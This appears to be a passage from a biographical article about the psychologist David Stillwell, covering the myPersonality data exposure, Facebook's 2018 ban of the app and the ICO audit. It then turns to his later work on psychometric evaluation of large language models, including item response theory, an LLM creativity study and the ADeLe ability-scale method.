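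The files contained no names, but this gave users little protection. Each user had a code that linked test scores to age, sex and location and, for many users, to status updates. For example, a record might describe a 41-year-old woman in a town of 20,000. Perhaps 125 people would fit that description, and an update about opening a bakery there could narrow it to one. If she had posted the same sentence publicly, a search for it might reveal her name in seconds. The searcher would then also have her neuroticism score, which she may never have shown anyone. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum told New Scientist that the anonymisation was easy to reverse. According to Varsity, software could have done the matching for millions of users.

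Facebook banned the app on 22 August. It had suspended more than 400 apps since March, but the only other app it had banned was Kogan's.

### Facebook's reasons and Stillwell's answers

In *An Update on Our App Investigation*, Archibong (2018) wrote that Facebook banned the app because its creators had refused an audit and had shared information with researchers and companies "with only limited protections in place".

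On the audit, Stillwell told Varsity that he was willing to give Facebook any information it was entitled to under its terms, which leaves open whether he thought those terms entitled it to an audit. When Fortune asked whether he had declined one, he would not say. In the BBC's *Facebook bans second Cambridge psychometric quiz app*, he said that the app had been "certified" as compliant, but that was soon after its launch in 2007 and is little evidence of how safely he stored the data a decade later.

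His answer about the limited protections was that users had given every necessary consent "explicitly and repeatedly". Fleishman pointed out that this does not address how secure the data was. People who agree to share their profiles with researchers have not agreed to have the password to that data made public, which was the strongest part of Facebook's case.

Stillwell could better defend sharing the data with researchers, because Facebook had known about it for years. SC Media reported that the data's registered users included Facebook researchers.

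It is harder to judge whether Stillwell and Kosinski shared data with companies. They say that they never shared any user's data for a commercial purpose. SC Media reports that they offered datasets to advertisers through their company, Cambridge Personality Research, while The Nation describes a targeting product called Preference Tool, which the company was selling by 2012. The company could have sold a product built from the data without handing the data over, so their denial may be literally true. But their website mentions only "some prototypes", a modest description of a company that they founded in 2010 and did not move to dissolve until 2015. The consent forms did warn users about business use, but only in general terms, as "academic and business purposes".

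News reports of the ban gave three different figures for the number of people affected. The Centre's figure of 2.4 million covered only the test takers who agreed to share their Facebook data. New Scientist's figure of about 3 million covered people whose information was in the exposed files. A spokesperson told Fleishman that Facebook's figure of 4 million was its best estimate of how many people had installed the app. That estimate is oddly low, because at least as many people should have installed the app as took a test on it. Facebook's records from the early years may have been incomplete, or many of the accounts may have closed. The estimate is also a poor guide to how many people shared their profiles, although Facebook presented it as that number when it promised to notify them.

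### The university and the regulator

The university regarded myPersonality as Stillwell's private venture and said it did not own or control the app or its data. Yet on its website, the Centre had called the database a "priceless academic resource" and likened Stillwell to Mark Zuckerberg.

The ICO announced an audit of the Centre in July 2018, in its *Investigation into data analytics for political purposes update*. By November it had made 42 recommendations. The auditors found no overall policy on who could access data, and had trouble establishing who had seen the personal data used in projects. The university had left research data off its register of information and had little oversight of researchers who worked on their own computers.

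However, the ICO did not consider enforcement action against the university, because it was not the relevant data controller, the body legally responsible for how the data was used. This matches the university's own position and suggests that Stillwell was responsible for myPersonality. The regulator was still investigating the app at that point, in particular whether someone could de-anonymise the whole dataset.

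In October 2020 the ICO told Parliament that it had finished its audit of the Centre. It also listed the organisations that had paid its penalties, and nobody connected with myPersonality was among them. Facebook had paid the largest penalty, £500,000, in November 2019 for failings in transparency and security.

### What Stillwell argued afterwards

Stillwell called the ban "nonsensical and purely for PR reasons", because nobody had used the app since July 2012. He was right that the ban stopped no data collection, but it came with a promise to notify about 4 million people, many of whom had probably forgotten taking the test. He also complained that Facebook had never told him which of its terms he had broken, which was a fair objection because Facebook had both made the accusation and ruled on it.

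Stillwell and Kosinski continued to defend data sharing, arguing that research benefits from "properly controlled sharing of anonymized data". They said they had stopped only because vetting projects, answering enquiries and complying with regulations had become too much work for two people.

The data was hard to keep "properly controlled" because about 280 people had registered to use it. If each had a 1% chance of leaking a password at some point, the chance of at least one leak would be 94%. Strict terms of use can't do much to prevent such leaks. A safer system would let researchers run their analyses on a central server without downloading anyone's records, but it would need staff and money. Stillwell and Kosinski's explanation for stopping is a good argument that two academics should not have been looking after data on millions of people by themselves.

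## Directing the Psychometrics Centre and measuring AI, 2019 to 2026

Stillwell stayed at Cambridge after the data disputes. The business school promoted him from lecturer to reader and then to Professor of Computational Social Science, and he rose from deputy director of the Psychometrics Centre to Academic Director. He held both of his current posts by 5 December 2024, when Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study challenges belief that AI can’t handle creative tasks* (2024) identified him by both titles. He also became deputy director of the school's MBA programme in September 2023.

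Stillwell, Kosinski and John Rust, who had directed the Centre in the myPersonality years, wrote a new edition of *Modern Psychometrics* (2021), a textbook on how to build and check tests. Since 2023 Stillwell has worked on applying such methods to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that give written answers. Progress in AI had surprised him, and in 2023 he admitted that he had expected machines to need decades before they could explain a joke.

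### Why benchmark scores predict and explain little

Researchers usually compare AI systems by the percentage of right answers they give on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. In October 2023 Stillwell and six others, from Microsoft Research Asia, Beijing Normal University and Cambridge, proposed an alternative. The group included José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia who had long argued for measuring abilities instead of performance on tasks.

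Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, criticise benchmarks on three grounds. First, scores predict little about performance beyond the tasks tested. BIG-Bench includes some biology and medicine among its more than 200 tasks, but an AI medical assistant will meet cases that the benchmark's designers didn't anticipate. Second, scores reveal little about why a model fails. A model that gets a physics problem wrong may have misread the question, made an arithmetic mistake or not known the physics, and a total score doesn't distinguish between these causes. Third, scores can be unreliable, because small changes to a question's wording can change the model's answer.

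Their remedy is to measure constructs. For example, they would measure a system's spatial reasoning to predict whether it can find its way around a new building, recognise a rotated shape and draw an engine. To find out only whether it can drive a car, they would test its driving. As evidence that AI systems have such constructs, they cite an analysis of 29 LLMs on 27 tasks, in which three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained most of the differences between models.

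Wang and colleagues overstate their case in their main example. They write that if a system excels at communication, clinical reasoning and problem solving, we can "confidently predict" its performance as a medical assistant without testing it on specific tasks. Psychologists can make predictions like this about people because they have spent decades checking test scores against later performance, but Wang and colleagues had no such evidence for AI.

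### Why human tests may mislead

Other researchers had already given personality questionnaires to LLMs. Stillwell had built his career on such questionnaires, but he and his co-authors warned against using them this way. Reversing the order of the questions changes a person's answers little but can change an LLM's a great deal, so an LLM's "extraversion" score may depend on the order of the questions.

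Even a stable score could mean something different for a machine than for a person. Quick thinking is a sign of intelligence in people, but small LLMs usually run faster than large ones, and that doesn't make them more intelligent.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend building new tests in three stages:

1. **Identify the constructs.** Experts can propose them from theory, or researchers can look for patterns in test results, as psychologists did to find the Big Five. For a medical assistant, communication skill might be one.
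2. **Measure them.** Test writers need questions that depend on communication skill and not on, say, spatial reasoning.
3. **Validate the test.** Researchers repeat it to check its reliability, then check its validity by asking, for example, whether systems with higher scores have more satisfied users.

Fang Luo of Beijing Normal University and Xing Xie of Microsoft started the project. Stillwell and five other authors conceived the idea and planned the paper's structure, and Xiting Wang and Liming Jiang drafted it. Microsoft Research Asia and Chinese, Spanish, European and American public funders funded the work. Invesco, an investment company, supported Stillwell and his Cambridge colleague Luning Sun through a donation to the business school.

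### Item response theory

For scoring, the group favours item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker on one scale. A common version gives the chance of a right answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

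Suppose a is 1 for every question. Model A gets 73% on a test whose questions all have difficulty 0, so its ability is about 1. Model B gets 50% on questions of difficulty 2, so its ability is 2. B is the stronger model despite its lower raw score. On a new question of difficulty 1, the formula gives A a 50% chance of answering correctly and B a 73% chance.

This is useful in AI, where developers may train models on published questions, so testers must keep writing new ones. Two models can be compared even if they take different tests, as long as the tests are linked, for example by shared questions. A computer can also choose each question to suit the model's estimated ability, which shortens the test.

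The weak point is b, the question's difficulty, which researchers normally estimate from other test takers' answers. Wang and colleagues' claim that the theory predicts success on unseen questions therefore holds for a question new to one model, but not for a question that no model has answered, unless researchers can work out its difficulty from its content. A later paper by some of the same authors makes this objection to most traditional versions of the theory.

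### One person or many?

Psychometrics also assumes that it is clear who took the test. A hundred answers from one person are different evidence from one answer each from a hundred people, and with an LLM it is hard to say which of these a researcher has. Wang and colleagues ask whether a model told to play different characters counts as different people, whether a retrained model still counts as the same person, and whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 belong to one population.

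They suggest treating the model as one person if its answers vary little and as a population if they vary a lot. The cut-off could come from human data. This isn't convincing, because a single erratic model would also give widely varying answers. It would then be counted as a population, when the right conclusion may be that nobody can measure it reliably.

The wording of a prompt, the instructions a user gives a model, can also affect scores. If rewording it changes scores at random, the test has a reliability problem. When one prompt consistently raises scores, the test may also be measuring a second ability, which is a validity problem. Wang and colleagues leave open whether testers should use ordinary prompts or search for the best ones. The answer probably depends on the test's purpose. An employer wants to know how well a model performs when ordinary staff use it, while a safety tester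 needs to know the most it can do.

### Measuring creativity

Stillwell and Fang Luo were corresponding authors on *Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, December 2024), which compared LLMs with people. Its 13 tasks covered divergent thinking (producing many different ideas), problem solving and creative writing. They included suggesting ways to keep warm on a desert island, suggesting improvements to a bicycle and writing a story based on emojis.

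The 467 human participants were applicants to a master's programme in China who did the tasks as part of their admission test, so they had good reason to try hard. Each did about half of the tasks. The researchers gave the same tasks to five LLMs between April and June 2023, and trained judges rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

Claude and GPT-4 did best, at the 52nd percentile of the human participants on average. The five models together averaged the 59th percentile for problem solving, the 55th for divergent thinking and only the 25th for creative writing. The models' answers also resembled one another more than people's did. The researchers tested an extra instruction to be original on GPT-3.5, and it made a significant difference on only one task.

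The best-known result is that ten answers from one model matched those of a group of 8 to 10 people. The researchers mixed ten answers from the model with answers from a random group of people and selected the ten highest-rated. They then varied the size of the group until half of those ten came from the model and half from people.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the "top ten" of 20 answers, ten from a model and ten from people, is just the better half. A model about as creative as the average person should match about ten people on this measure, and the percentiles had already shown that these models were close to average. The models did worse when the competition was harder. In most tasks the five models together supplied about half of all the answers, but on average only a third of the overall top ten.

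The study also has to assume an answer to whether a model should be treated as a person or a population, since it treats repeated answers from one model as if they came from a team. That is reasonable for a company deciding whether to ask a chatbot ten times or hold a meeting, but less reasonable as a claim about a model's creativity, because the answers are so alike.

Stillwell helped to conceive the study, design its methods and analyse the data, while Sun and Yuzhuo Yuan wrote the first draft. The results apply to models from the spring of 2023, and Sun and colleagues expected later ones to do better.

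### The doctor who passes the exam

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a short paper from May 2025, returns to the medical assistant and asks readers to imagine hiring "Dr. A.I.", a junior doctor with excellent exam results. Its warning is based on an earlier test by other researchers, in which GPT-4 passed Japan's medical licensing exams but LLMs sometimes chose prohibited options, which a doctor must never take. One example is euthanasia, which is illegal in Japan (Cambridge Judge Business School, *How psychometrics can enhance AI healthcare evaluation*, 2025). A total score counts such a choice the same as any other wrong answer.

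Exam results are useful for hiring people because a human doctor who passes rarely makes wild errors elsewhere, but an AI that passes may still make them. Stillwell told the business school that the next patient may have "something that no one has ever seen before", and that benchmarks may not show how an AI doctor would handle such a case. He thinks AI can support patient care, but said "we still have a long way to go" in evaluating it.

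*Beyond Benchmarks* recommends measuring constructs such as empathy in realistic situations. For example, an actor could play a patient who has just received tragic news and talk to the chatbot, and judges could rate its replies. Such a test has no answer key that developers could train a model on.

The paper also proposes a plan for human oversight. If a test predicts that the AI will fail on a case, the clinic rejects its output. If the test predicts clear success, the clinic accepts the output, and doctors check only the borderline cases. This would save doctors a lot of time, but it requires very accurate predictions. If "clear success" means a 95% chance of being right, one in 20 unchecked answers will be wrong. The paper reports no experiment to show whether any test could predict accurately enough. Stillwell contributed to the paper's ideas and methods and helped obtain funding, and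 Sun wrote the draft.

### ADeLe: matching abilities to demands

A much larger project did test such predictions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature on 1 April 2026, introduced ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels). Stillwell is 18th of its 26 authors, and the corresponding authors are Lexin Zhou, Xie and Hernández-Orallo. One version of a March 2025 preprint with the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) lists the other 25 authors but not him, so the method is a product of his wider circle and not mainly his own work.

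ADeLe rates the demands of each question on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover thinking skills such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual the question is and how long a person would take to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5+. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with numbers.

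The researchers wrote a guide for each scale, with examples at every level, and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers also rated a sample and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's ratings scored 0.86 for agreement with theirs, on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

Next, they gave the questions to 15 LLMs. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success, provided no other demand is higher. For example, Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model in the test, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would push that percentage below 40, but the model's ability would still be 4.3.

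The 18 numbers together make an ability profile. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but it will probably fail because the question requires level 4 of the second and the model has only level 2.

### How well the predictions work

For their main predictions, the researchers trained a random forest, a standard statistical model, instead of comparing the two profiles directly. It predicted each LLM's successes from the demand levels and from how easy each question was to guess. They measured its accuracy by AUC, as in the 2013 study of Likes. Here, AUC is the chance that a question the LLM got right receives a higher prediction than one it got wrong. The preprint compares this method with two others that work from the text of the question.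 The reported figures are averages across the 15 LLMs, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama model | Word-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Demand levels have no advantage over the fine-tuned Llama model on familiar tasks, but their lead grows as the questions become less familiar. The last row matters most in practice, because a "new" task could still come from a benchmark with similar tasks in the training data, such as physics questions after training on chemistry questions. On new benchmarks, the AUC for OpenAI's o1, the strongest LLM tested, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. An AUC of 0.71 is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but too low for a clinic to stop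 checking them.

Microsoft says *ADeLe* is about 88% accurate at predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. The figure appears to be the AUC of 0.88 that the preprint reports for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. The AUC on new tasks was 0.85, and an AUC is not a percentage of correct predictions.

The questions were also cleaner than those real users ask. The researchers dropped more than a quarter of their original set, mostly because GPT-4o judged a question faulty or because two grading models disagreed about GPT-4o's answer. Removing doubtful grades makes sense, but it probably made GPT-4o look more predictable than it is in ordinary use, where many questions are ambiguous.

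### Fixed scales and a changing population

ADeLe's main advantage over item response theory and factor analysis is that a model's score doesn't depend on which other models took the test. Factor analysis finds only abilities on which test takers differ. If every model in a sample can write fluent English, fluency disappears from the results. The ADeLe Team point out in a 2026 essay that one analysis of LLMs found three factors, another two and another only one. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) adds that the factors often just reflect model size. Psychologists rarely have the problem of results changing with the sample, because human populations change far more slowly than populations of models.

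Fixed scales avoid it, but someone has to choose them. The ADeLe Team write that the initial choice of abilities is "not that relevant", provided researchers then test which ones help predict results. This makes the method flexible, but it also makes good predictions weak evidence that these 18 abilities are the right ones. The scales also depend on GPT-4o's ratings, and the profiles describe models under one set of prompts, so prompt sensitivity remains a problem.

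The team also used ADeLe to check 14 benchmarks. For each, they listed the abilities its designers claimed it measured and those it actually measured, then calculated what share of all these abilities were on both lists. The highest share was 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero. Many benchmarks clearly test a mix of abilities, though the standard seems strict. For example, one civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also requires considerable knowledge.

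This helps explain why researchers disagree about whether LLMs can reason. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on an easy "reasoning" test and below 15% on a hard one. Researchers who reported success and those who reported failure could both be right, because they tested different levels of difficulty.

ADeLe's first version is already dated because it has few good questions at level 5 or above, and even in the preprint some models had abilities beyond 5. The researchers plan to add a second set of levels, up to 10, for the hardest questions, leaving the lower levels unchanged so that old and new scores stay comparable.
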